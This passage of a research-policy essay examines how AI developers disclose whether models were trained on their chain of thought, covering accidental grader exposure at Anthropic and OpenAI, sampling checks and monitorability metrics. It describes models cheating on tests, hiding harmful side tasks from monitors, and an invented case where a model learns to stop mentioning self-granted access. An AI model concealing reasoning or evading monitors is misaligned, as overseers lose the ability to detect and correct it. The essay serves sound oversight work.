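It is also unclear whether "direct grading" includes penalties on length, which may be the most important question for Astra. OpenAI attributes most of the fall in monitorability to Astra's shorter and less informative reasoning. A length penalty would be an obvious possible cause, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would count one as grading pressure. In November 2026, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra linked less transparent reasoning to architecture, training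 methods, the wish to save computing and greater capability. Even a complete denial of grading would therefore leave much of the decline unexplained.

Other common phrases are even weaker. A METR staff member writes in the blog *Planned Obsolescence* that many companies have said they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on the chain of thought. Nobody can check whether a company has done this, because "too much" is undefined. A promise to follow the industry norm also leaves it unclear whether a developer trained on the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to avoid training the reasoning for purposes other than improving outputs and actions, so a developer may still score the reasoning if it believes that doing so will improve the outputs. The Forum also names a possible exception for process supervision, in which a grader scores the individual steps of the reasoning.

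### Anthropic's changing cards, and what silence means

Anthropic has not consistently stated in its model cards whether a model was trained on its reasoning. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very thorough and had a section on whether the model's reasoning was faithful, but Greenblatt found nothing in it about training on that reasoning. Anthropic then clarified this for both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in the latter's card. The information was apparently missing again from the Opus 4.5 card.

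Outsiders learned that some later models weren't supposed to be trained on their reasoning only when they heard that it had happened by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses one case, in which Anthropic accidentally trained on the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in around 8% of episodes. If this was an accident, Anthropic must have meant to keep the reasoning from the graders used in those episodes. Readers shouldn't have to infer a company's policy from reports of accidents.

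*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced Anthropic's latest models in November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the models' card and earlier versions. The wording may have stayed the same because the practice did, but companies also copy standard text from card to card, and readers can't tell whether anyone checked it again. A statement about training on reasoning should therefore name the model and give the date the developer last checked the claim.

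Greenblatt thought Anthropic's silence about Sonnet 4.5 was, naively, some evidence that the company had trained against the model's reasoning and didn't want to disclose this. He also thought it quite likely that Anthropic just hadn't got around to disclosing, or was secretive by default. To see how both can be right, suppose half of all companies train on reasoning, and 90% of these stay silent. If 60% of the other companies also stay silent, a silent company has a 60% chance of being one that trains on reasoning, only slightly above the initial 50%. If disclosure becomes normal and only 10% of the other companies stay silent, the chance rises to 90%. Silence is therefore stronger evidence when disclosure is more common, which supports Greenblatt's view that outsiders should put pressure on companies that don't disclose.

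If a developer doesn't say whether it trained a model on its reasoning, outsiders can't tell from the style of the traces. Some readers suspected Anthropic of rewarding readable reasoning because its models' traces looked unusually tidy, while others thought models might write that way without such training.

The table gives dated statements by five companies. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI record what Greenblatt found in 2025, and both companies have released newer models since. OpenAI has also released GPT-6.2 since Astra, and Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. None of the entries can be assumed to apply to a newer model.

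| Company | What it has stated | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra: "fairly confident" that there were no significant direct grading pressures on the reasoning | Ambiguous. The statement does not settle length penalties, fine-tuning on traces, filtering or what counts as significant |
| Anthropic | October 2025: clarified its practice for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. November 2025: apparently nothing in the Opus 4.5 card | An answer for two models, then silence for Opus 4.5. Neither settles the matter for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
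| Google DeepMind | 2025: nothing on training against the reasoning. 2026: told METR that its models do not use architectures that reason in internal signals instead of text | Silence in 2025. The later answer concerns architecture and does not address training |
| Meta | 2026: gave METR the same answer about architecture | Does not address training on reasoning |
| xAI | 2025: nothing on training against the reasoning | Silence in 2025 |

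According to *Planned Obsolescence*, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave METR an answer about their models' architecture. That answer is useful because monitoring depends on models that reason in text, but a company could answer truthfully and still show every grader the reasoning trace during training.

### Trade secrets and the outside reviewer

Companies can object that a full answer would give away their methods. This objection is stronger for some of the six questions than for others. A competitor gains little from learning that a safety grader received the reasoning or that a developer penalised length, but it could gain a lot from the grader's exact instructions, the formula for the penalty or the rules for selecting fine-tuning examples. DeepSeek published much of this for R1, but a company that makes its money selling access to a closed model has more to lose.

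Greenblatt answers that companies with strong objections could give the details to outsiders without a conflict of interest, such as METR, who would then publish their conclusions. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also considers it valuable for developers to be able to give specific technical details to third parties who won't pass them on. It adds that an ordinary evaluation before release can't show whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

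But the GPT-5 assurance came from an arrangement much like the one Greenblatt proposes, and the public still got a vague sentence that nobody had verified. *Planned Obsolescence* helps explain why this can happen even with a willing reviewer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, staff had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment risk. They couldn't ask a company to "describe your training process in detail", which might have turned up a problem nobody had thought of. The answers went through lawyers and communications staff before METR received them. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

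A reviewer can learn more by asking follow-up questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked for assurances similar to those on the GPT-5 checklist, then followed up in writing and in interviews with employees. For questions about whether a model was trained on its reasoning, the most useful evidence would be records of what each grader received, because the reviewer could compare them with the company's answers.

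Confidential review therefore suits the details, but it is a poor substitute for public answers to the six questions. The developer can publish which practices it used and roughly how much of the training they affected, and reserve formulas, prompts and selection rules for the reviewer. The reviewer should publish its conclusion on each question, whether it saw records or only the developer's answers, and whether the developer could change the reviewer's text. If a developer won't answer even the basic questions in public, a reviewer's conclusion is still much better than no answer.

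### A statement for Corvid-2

The text below, also invented, would replace Larkfield's one-sentence denial. It makes the company look worse because Larkfield admits to training on the chain of thought in two ways, but readers can see which practices might have affected the traces and ask about each one.

> This statement describes how we set up all of Corvid-2's training after pretraining, and we last checked it on 2 March 2026. No grader was meant to receive the model's reasoning, but we have not yet searched our records for graders that received it by mistake. No human rater saw the reasoning or a summary of it. We did train on the chain of thought in two other ways. First, we penalised long reasoning during reinforcement learning, based only on the number of words. The penalty applied to maths and coding tasks, which made up 70% of episodes and 85% of the reasoning the model wrote. Second,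 before reinforcement learning, we fine-tuned the model on 40,000 reasoning traces from our earlier model, Corvid-1. A safety grader had read Corvid-1's reasoning during its training, so Corvid-2 may have inherited habits from it. We selected these traces from 52,000, removing 11,600 for wrong answers or mixed languages and 400 because the model wrote about cheating. Our staff read traces during reinforcement learning, found faults in 12 of 900 coding tasks, repaired those tasks and continued training. We did not search the other tasks for faults that the traces might not reveal. We are withholding the formula for the length penalty and the instructions for the filter, but the Tern Institute, an outside reviewer, has both, as well as the settings for every grader. It will publish its conclusions without our approval.

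## Finding and reporting accidental training on reasoning

In its revised statement, Larkfield admits that it has not searched its records for graders that received Corvid-2's reasoning by mistake. Until it does, the statement describes only what Larkfield intended graders to receive. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI found that graders had received reasoning the companies meant to hide from them, including during the training of models already released.

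### Anthropic's errors

The earliest known case involved Claude Opus 4. According to Redwood Research, graders saw the model's reasoning during training, apparently because Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Without a clear policy, a check would have had no rule to enforce.

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had a public rule against training on the chain of thought. On 5 December, it added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had left the subject out, to clarify that it had continued to refrain from such training (Anthropic, 2025).

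Two errors then affected the next Opus model, 4.6. Anthropic reported the smaller one in that model's card. According to Redwood Research, it exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed the larger one in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had let graders see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all of which involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic had released at least two affected models before reporting it.

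Anthropic describes the exposure in three ways that differ slightly in meaning. It writes in one passage that the error "allowed reward code to see" the reasoning, which describes access. It writes in another that the exposure "would have applied some supervision" to the reasoning, and in a third that the error led to "the reward signal considering scratchpad content". Readers need to know which description is accurate, because reward code can receive a trace without using it to calculate the reward. Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning.

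One reader of Redwood Research's post on these errors doubted that they had any effect. The reader argued that in an office task the grader only checks whether the work was done, so the reasoning can't change the score. Another reader replied that developers also give graders general rules of conduct, and that even a grader checking only for finished work might mark down an attempt if its reasoning included a plan to cheat. Anthropic says that in some cases the reasoning was given to preference models, which predict the responses people would prefer. This supports the second reader's argument, at least for those episodes.

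The error lasted into the next release. A reader of Redwood Research's post says it affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic reports "technical errors" that affected roughly 0.1%. This is a large improvement, but some reasoning was still exposed after the company knew about the problem.

Comparing the models gives little sign that exposure had a simple effect. Anthropic instructed several of them to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, and told them the monitor could read their reasoning. At the highest reasoning effort, Mythos Preview mentioned the side task in its reasoning in only about 21% of attempts. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which the same error had affected, mentioned it in about 99%. Opus 4.7 mentioned it in 77% and Opus 4.8 in 93%. If the error were the main reason Mythos Preview mentioned the task so rarely, the two 4.6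 models should have mentioned it less often too. But the models differ in many other ways, and a comparison like this could easily miss a small effect.

Anthropic also fine-tunes new models on transcripts from earlier ones, in a chain that goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters that could read the reasoning had screened some of those transcripts, and Anthropic lists this screening as a second exception to its policy.

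Anthropic still rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but acknowledged that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security showed it was not working rigorously enough for more capable models. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's argument for safety does not rely much on readable reasoning, and that the company probably takes more care over the parts it does rely on.

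### OpenAI's search of its past training

In the same post, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training, and had heard that some people at the company put a lot of effort into this. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had also accidentally trained on its models' reasoning.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, and used it to scan earlier training runs. According to Redwood Research's review of the disclosure, OpenAI found that graders had received the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

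Even careful staff could miss such an error. Redwood Research guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic build training tasks in parallel, that any of these tasks can expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody is responsible for checking them all. If this is right, preventing the error requires someone to check what the graders receive, in addition to a policy and staff who want to follow it.

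### Sampling what graders received

The simplest check is to draw random episodes from the training records and read the exact text that went to the grader. The settings alone are not enough, since they may show only what staff intended. If a share p of episodes exposes the reasoning, the chance that n random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 8% exposure, each sample has a 92% chance of looking clean. The chance that 36 samples all look clean is 0.92³⁶, or about 5%, so 36 samples give about a 95% chance of finding the error. When the exposed share is small, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by that share.

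| Case | Share exposed | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance of a hit in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 36 | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 199 | 78% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 10% |
| Opus 4.6, late error | under 0.01% | at least 30,000 | under 1% |

Redwood Research argue that reading 100 samples would probably have caught the 8% error, if the person reading them knew graders weren't supposed to see the reasoning. They estimate that this check would have taken a few hours when the error affected the 4.6 models. A check at that point would have been too late for those models but could have prevented the error in Mythos Preview.

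A developer that finds nothing should report how many inputs it read. If it reads 100 samples and all are clean, it can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of inputs are affected, which would not exclude an error the size of OpenAI's. With 3,000 clean samples, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

A developer can find rare errors more easily by targeting its samples than by sampling the whole run evenly. A fault in one set of tasks tends to expose every episode from that set, so a developer with 2,000 sets could read one input from each and catch many faults that would take 30,000 random samples to find. Redwood Research also suggests concentrating some of the effort on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. If an error exposes 0.01% of all episodes, and all the exposed episodes fall in the last 1% of the run, then 1% of the episodes in that stretch are exposed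 and 299 samples from it are enough.

A program can also search every grader input, rather than a sample, for the text of the matching trace. It would find word-for-word copies but miss summaries and paraphrases, so a developer would still want people to read some of the inputs. None of these checks works on past training unless the developer has kept the inputs.

### Changing only the trace

Sampling shows whether a grader received the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning affected the score. To test this, Redwood Research proposes that the developer take a finished attempt, change only the reasoning, and send it to the grader again. If the grader is a program that always gives the same score for the same input, any change in the score proves that the reasoning affected it.

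When the grader is an AI model, it may give the same attempt different scores, so the developer needs many pairs. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and repeated scores for one attempt have a standard deviation of 1. An average shift of half a point would be just distinguishable from noise after about 31 pairs, and a shift of a tenth of a point after about 770.

The result also depends on how the developer changes the reasoning. A grader might react only when a model writes that it intends to cheat. Deleting ordinary traces, or swapping them between attempts, would then barely change the average score, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the grader ignores reasoning. The developer should also insert the kind of passage it worries about losing, such as an admission of cheating, and report that result separately. A null result doesn't prove that the reasoning was hidden from the grader,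 so this test works best alongside sampling.

Both checks can run before training starts. One reader of Redwood Research's post called this kind of error a solved problem in software development, where automatic tests block a faulty change before anybody uses it. A developer could put a unique string in the reasoning of a dummy attempt and reject any training task in which the string reaches the grader. Redwood estimated that a process to catch faulty tasks fairly reliably would take a couple of weeks of one person's time. Redwood was guessing from outside, and a large company's systems may be messier than it imagines, but even ten times as much work would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

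### What OpenAI's evidence rules out

Once a developer has found an exposure, it must determine whether the model learned anything from it. Buck Shlegeris assessed OpenAI's two pieces of evidence on this question in the Redwood Research review. First, OpenAI compared the affected grader with graders that couldn't see the reasoning and found no easily measurable difference in the scores. Second, it found that a monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again saw no effect on the monitorability score.

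This is moderately strong evidence because it rules out a large, obvious effect, which had been a reasonable fear. Shlegeris wrote that it removed about 80% of the extra concern he would have felt on learning that the models had been trained this way.

Some doubt remains, partly because OpenAI's comparison was noisy. As a baseline, OpenAI measured how often two graders agreed when neither saw the reasoning and their instructions differed slightly. If such graders disagree in, say, 3% of cases, the comparison cannot rule out a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. Redwood Research would have preferred a more direct measure, the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the scores during training.

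A rare effect could also not show up in the monitorability score. Shlegeris describes a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those episodes. The model could then have learned to stop mentioning those goals without otherwise changing its reasoning. OpenAI staff told him that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. He roughly estimated a 3% chance that the exposure had led the affected models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things in their reasoning.

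Even in that case, the reasoning would probably still reveal a plan to do something harmful, and monitors watching the model work would catch about as much as before. OpenAI would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals. It could miss a warning sign, and might then pass the problem on by training a new model on this one's outputs.

#### Why the scale of training matters

A percentage doesn't show how many times the grader penalised a thought. Redwood Research speculate that the whole reinforcement learning run might have used ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Assuming, for illustration, an average of 20,000 tokens per episode, that makes 500 million episodes. The grader would have received the reasoning in 1.5% of them, or 7.5 million, and penalised a thought in 0.1% of those, or 7,500. In a run a thousand times smaller, the same percentages would give only seven or eight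 penalised thoughts. A model might well learn a habit from 7,500 penalties but almost certainly wouldn't from eight.

OpenAI knows how large the run was but treats the figure as commercially sensitive. Shlegeris calls it the most important fact missing from the disclosure. He thinks the run may have been so large that even a tiny fraction of it would involve more training than almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines.

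In calculating that fraction, he multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gives the product as 1.5e-4, or 150 in a million. The correct product is 1.5e-5, or 15 in a million. With ten trillion tokens, the power-seeking scenario would therefore involve about 150 million tokens of affected training, not the 1.5 billion that his figure implies. A small experiment with 200 training steps, 500 attempts per step and 2,000 tokens per attempt uses 200 million tokens, so the corrected scenario is about the same size as such an experiment rather than much larger.

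Shlegeris's wider argument still holds, because the evidence allows an amount of training pressure that might matter, but his power-seeking example is ten times weaker than it appears in print. He also considers the case in which the reasoning changed the score in 1% of affected episodes, which OpenAI's comparison of graders can't exclude. In that case the product of 1.5% and 1% is indeed 1.5e-4, and the 1.5 billion tokens in his footnote are correct. Both figures also depend on his guess about the size of the run and on an assumption that the effect of training shrinks in proportion to the share of the reward that depends on the reasoning. He knows of no strong evidence against that assumption and expects researchers at frontier companies to know much more about it.

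OpenAI gave some indication of the scale of the accidental training without publishing the figures. It reported that, in all but one of its experiments that deliberately applied training pressure to the reasoning, more samples were affected than in any released model. The properties it measured did not change. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties, which include how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model may learn to stop making rare admissions faster or slower than it learns to sound confident, and Shlegeris asked for experiments aimed at rare admissions.

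This case is more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI. Shlegeris considers it reasonable if its unsupported statements are true, but not at all convincing to someone who assumes OpenAI presented its evidence selectively. OpenAI showed him a draft and improved the public account by adding answers to all of his most important questions.

### Does an honest report cost more than silence?

After Anthropic disclosed that its graders had seen reasoning, a post criticized it with "inadequate processes" in the title. The same post praised OpenAI, whose graders had also seen reasoning but which had not yet disclosed it. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to check for accidental training on reasoning.

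Redwood Research thanked Anthropic for its openness and said it helped with trust, but argued that Anthropic should have changed its process when it found a small exposure in Opus 4.6. This criticism seems fair. If disclosure protected companies from criticism, a company could report the same mistake with every model and never fix it. OpenAI's report got a milder reception. It came with a detector and tests for harm, and OpenAI sent critics a draft in advance. Two cases are too few to show that these steps made the difference, but they are a sensible way to report bad news.

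The greater unfairness is to companies that search for exposures. Suppose one developer has four exposures and reports all four, while another has eight, never searches and reports none. A reader who counts reported incidents will prefer the worse company. A developer that has never said whether graders may see its models' reasoning also has no stated policy to violate.

Outsiders can partly correct for this by asking every developer what it searched, how and when. A report of no incidents deserves credit only if the developer also answers those questions. Larkfield's admission that it hasn't searched is more useful than a confident denial without evidence, but it should not count in the company's favour for long. When an incident does come to light, the fair grounds for criticism are how long the error lasted, whether it had happened before and whether the company had a working check.

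### What an incident report should contain

An incident report should let outsiders judge the possible harm without having to trust the company's conclusion. Companies have most readily disclosed the share of episodes affected, but that figure is not enough. They should also report when in training the exposure happened, what the grader could do with the reasoning, and how many traces contained something the developer would not want a model to learn to hide.

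If a company publishes both the number and the share of episodes that were exposed, a competitor can calculate the size of the training run. The number of exposed traces that mention cheating doesn't reveal the run's size, and it is closer to what a reader needs. The company can give the total number of exposed episodes to an outside reviewer.

The table lists the fields, filled in for an invented error that Larkfield finds when it finally searches its records.

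| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Models affected, and models searched | Corvid-2. We also searched Corvid-1's records and found no unintended exposure, but we had not kept those from its first month of training. |
| What the grader received and did with it | A model that rates customer-service replies from 0 to 10 received the full reasoning with each reply. Its instructions do not mention reasoning. |
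| Share and timing | 0.6% of reinforcement learning episodes and 0.3% of the reasoning, all in the last fifth of the run. |
| Cause | On 9 January an engineer changed the logging code, which then sent the whole transcript to this grader. |
| How and when we found it | On 20 March, ten weeks later. We read 3,000 random grader inputs and found reasoning in 17. We then searched every input to get the shares above. |
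| Effect on scores | Deleting the reasoning from 2,000 exposed attempts changed the average score by 0.02 points, too little to tell from noise. Adding a sentence about cheating lowered it by 1.4 points. |
| Sensitive content exposed | 60 exposed traces mentioned cheating. |
| Tests for harm | We saw no change in monitorability across the affected stage. We have not repeated the training without the error. |
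| What we cannot rule out | Corvid-2 may mention cheating less often than it would have without the error, and our tests may be too coarse to show this. |
| Repair | We fixed the logging code. A training task now has to pass a test with marked reasoning before we use it, and we will not train later models on Corvid-2's traces. |
| Earlier statements this corrects | Our statement of 2 March, in which we said we had not searched for accidental exposure. |
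| What we withheld, and who has it | The total number of episodes. The Tern Institute has this number and the grader records, and will publish its own conclusions. |

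## Measuring whether reasoning can still be monitored

Larkfield wrote in its incident report that it saw no change in monitorability across the affected stage of training. A reader can't judge that claim without knowing what Larkfield measured. Since training records don't show spillover, a disclosure needs measurements of the finished model as well as an account of its training.

### Outside access and four indicators

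*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes what developers should disclose each quarter or with each new model. Davies wrote the first version with Oliver Guest for a workshop at the ICML machine learning conference in July 2026. It listed outside access to traces and four indicators (naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift). The November version adds details of the model's architecture and groups them with outside access as a fifth indicator.

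The list comes from 21 candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Outside access scored highest, with 22 out of 25. Training pressure on the chain of thought scored only 12, because Davies and Bearman think outsiders can't verify it and companies won't want to reveal it. This now looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the share of episodes in which graders received the model's reasoning, and a reviewer with the grader records could check those figures.

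**Outside access** means that qualified outsiders, such as government testers and accredited researchers, can read the raw traces. Without the traces, nobody outside the company can reproduce the other scores. Outsiders also need details of the model's architecture, because a model may still write a trace while doing more of its reasoning internally.

The terms of outside evaluators' access can matter a lot. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. OpenAI reports that Apollo had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later asked the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, to temporarily use only OpenAI's models to process raw reasoning traces. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and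 harder to compare, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. A company that claims credit for outside access should state who could read which models' traces, for how long and with what tools.

**Naturalness** is whether a person can still follow the language of the trace. An AI grader, calibrated against human raters, scores each trace from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and the developer publishes the average for each type of task. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt for a grader that also scores coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Scoring coverage is useful because a trace can be easy to follow and still leave out the decisive step.

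**Faithfulness** is whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. It can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Testers add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the trace mentions it. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.
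- The model may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words themselves mean little. Testers alter or remove parts of the trace and see whether the answers get worse as expected.
- The wording may carry a hidden code. Testers rephrase the trace without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance drops.

Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters. OpenAI's researchers argue that a monitor only has to predict what the model does, and that it can often do this from an incomplete chain of thought. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. A low score on one faithfulness test is therefore a reason to investigate, but only weak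 evidence that monitoring has failed.

**Detection** is the share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses in standard scenarios. Developers should also explain how the monitor they tested differs from the one they use in practice. **Uplift** is how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning. Developers measure it by comparing monitors that see only the actions, only the reasoning, or both.

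Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three companies got the same rating on every indicator.

| Indicator | Rating for all three | What the companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access and architecture | Partial | All three gave METR raw traces for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share architecture details that are highly relevant to risk. Google DeepMind says it may give access to raw traces for a specific purpose. |
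| Naturalness | Partial | All three report on legibility, but only Google DeepMind uses the proposed kind of score. |
| Faithfulness | Partial | Anthropic and OpenAI publish results from different tests. Google DeepMind covers the subject in research papers but not systematically in its safety reports. |
| Detection | Partial | All three report how well monitors catch misbehaviour, using different tasks and set-ups. |
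| Uplift | Full | OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare all three kinds of monitor. Anthropic compares monitors with and without the reasoning on one sabotage test. |

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all the indicators is feasible because at least one company has reported each one. That premise is true only if partial reports count, since uplift is the only indicator that any company reports in full. The full rating they give Anthropic for uplift also looks generous, because they usually rate a disclosure as partial if it covers a single domain or method.

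### How OpenAI calculates monitorability

The most widely used score comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI announced in December 2025 in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model reasons honestly in French and the monitor doesn't understand French, the model is unmonitorable for that monitor. The score is

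g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating attempts that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest attempts that it doesn't flag. Suppose Larkfield runs the same monitor on 1,000 attempts by each of its two models:

| Model | What it did | Attempts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvid-1 | Cheated | 500 | 400 | 100 |
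| Corvid-1 | Was honest | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Corvid-2 | Cheated | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Corvid-2 | Was honest | 900 | 45 | 855 |

The monitor catches 80% of the cheating by either model and correctly clears 95% of the honest attempts, so the score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 for both models. The score would be 0.25 with a monitor that flagged half of all attempts at random, and 0 with one that flagged every attempt.

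Guan and colleagues chose this formula because more common measures change with the amount of cheating. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about Corvid-2 90% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of cheating caught with the share of flags that are correct, would be 0.86 for Corvid-1 and 0.71 for Corvid-2, even though the monitor being evaluated distinguishes cheating from honesty equally well in both.

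A developer should still publish the two rates separately. If the monitor caught 95% of the cheating and left 80% of the honest attempts alone, the score would also be 0.76, but the monitor would miss only a quarter as much cheating.

#### Knowing the right answer

To calculate the score, testers have to know what the model did without relying on its reasoning. OpenAI uses three kinds of test, including outcome-property tests and process tests. In outcome-property tests, the result reveals the behaviour. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes all the task's tests, the model must have cheated. In process tests, experts have listed the theorems that any correct solution needs, and the monitor has to find one of the valid routes in the reasoning trace. Process tests have no clear negative cases, so OpenAI sets their true negative rate to 1.

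Intervention tests are harder to score. Testers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and ask the monitor whether it influenced the answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% with one. The hint must be responsible for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of the answers that match it. A monitor therefore gets full credit for its true positive rate if it flags at least 71% of those answers.

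This rule is lenient. In the example, the model actually follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint causes 94% of the matching answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint influenced and still get full credit. An average across OpenAI's tests combines scores with different meanings, so it works better for comparing models on the same tests than for estimating how much misbehaviour a monitor would catch.

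### What an average can hide

Suppose Larkfield tests Corvid-2 before and after a stage of training. Each time, the model misbehaves in 1,000 attempts, usually by cheating on tests but occasionally by giving itself access it doesn't need. During the training, it learns to stop mentioning this access in its reasoning.

| Misbehaviour | Cases each time | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
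| Cheated on tests | 990 | 792 | 802 |
| Gave itself unneeded access | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 801 | 802 |

With a true negative rate of 0.95, the overall score rises from 0.761 to 0.762. Larkfield could truthfully report that monitorability had not fallen, although its monitor now misses every case of the more worrying behaviour.

Publishing the result and the number of cases for each test would reveal this loss, but only if the behaviour occurs often enough to measure. In its card for Astra, OpenAI leaves out any outcome-property result based on fewer than three cases of the behaviour. This is sensible because such a result would be mostly noise, but it means the rarest behaviours can go unreported. A developer therefore learns less from these tests when its model behaves better. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) has no outcome-property result because the model never misbehaved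 on the only test of this kind that OpenAI had made public.

Statements about goals are even harder to check, because if a model writes that it wants more power but never acts on it, testers have no independent record to compare with the trace. For the same reason, a steady score couldn't show whether OpenAI's accidental exposure had taught its models to stop mentioning such goals. A developer could use the same prompts before and after a stage of training and count how often the traces mention these goals. A drop could mean that the model no longer has them or that it no longer writes about them, but readers would at least know that something had changed.

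### What the newest results show

OpenAI calls the decrease in Astra's monitorability "substantial". It also listed the decrease among the main points of its *Safety overview* (2026), so readers didn't have to search the system card for it.

In ordinary conditions, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, but that shouldn't reassure customers, because they get the traces Astra actually writes, including the short ones. With both models at medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower in almost every test.

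How well reasoning can be monitored doesn't depend only on its length. In one test, OpenAI added a patient's self-diagnosis to a medical case. This shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like independent grounds for them in its reasoning, even in long traces.

Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, but some of this improvement is misleading. In a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to hide them. Monitors that saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice, generally did worse than with Sol. OpenAI deserves credit for explaining these results, since the scores alone could easily have misled readers.

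Astra's traces may be shorter because it can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI measured the hardest competition maths problems each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The limit was problems rated at 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. But if even part of the rise is real, Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning on moderately difficult tasks. AISI also found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable, though more compressed than that of earlier models.

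In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Newer models control their chains of thought much better, so a good monitorability score in ordinary conditions may not hold if a model tries to hide something.

The decline extends beyond one model and one developer's tests. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though the company still found the model's reasoning legible and informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They base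 this on two measures they call imperfect, one of which is what a model can do without writing any reasoning.

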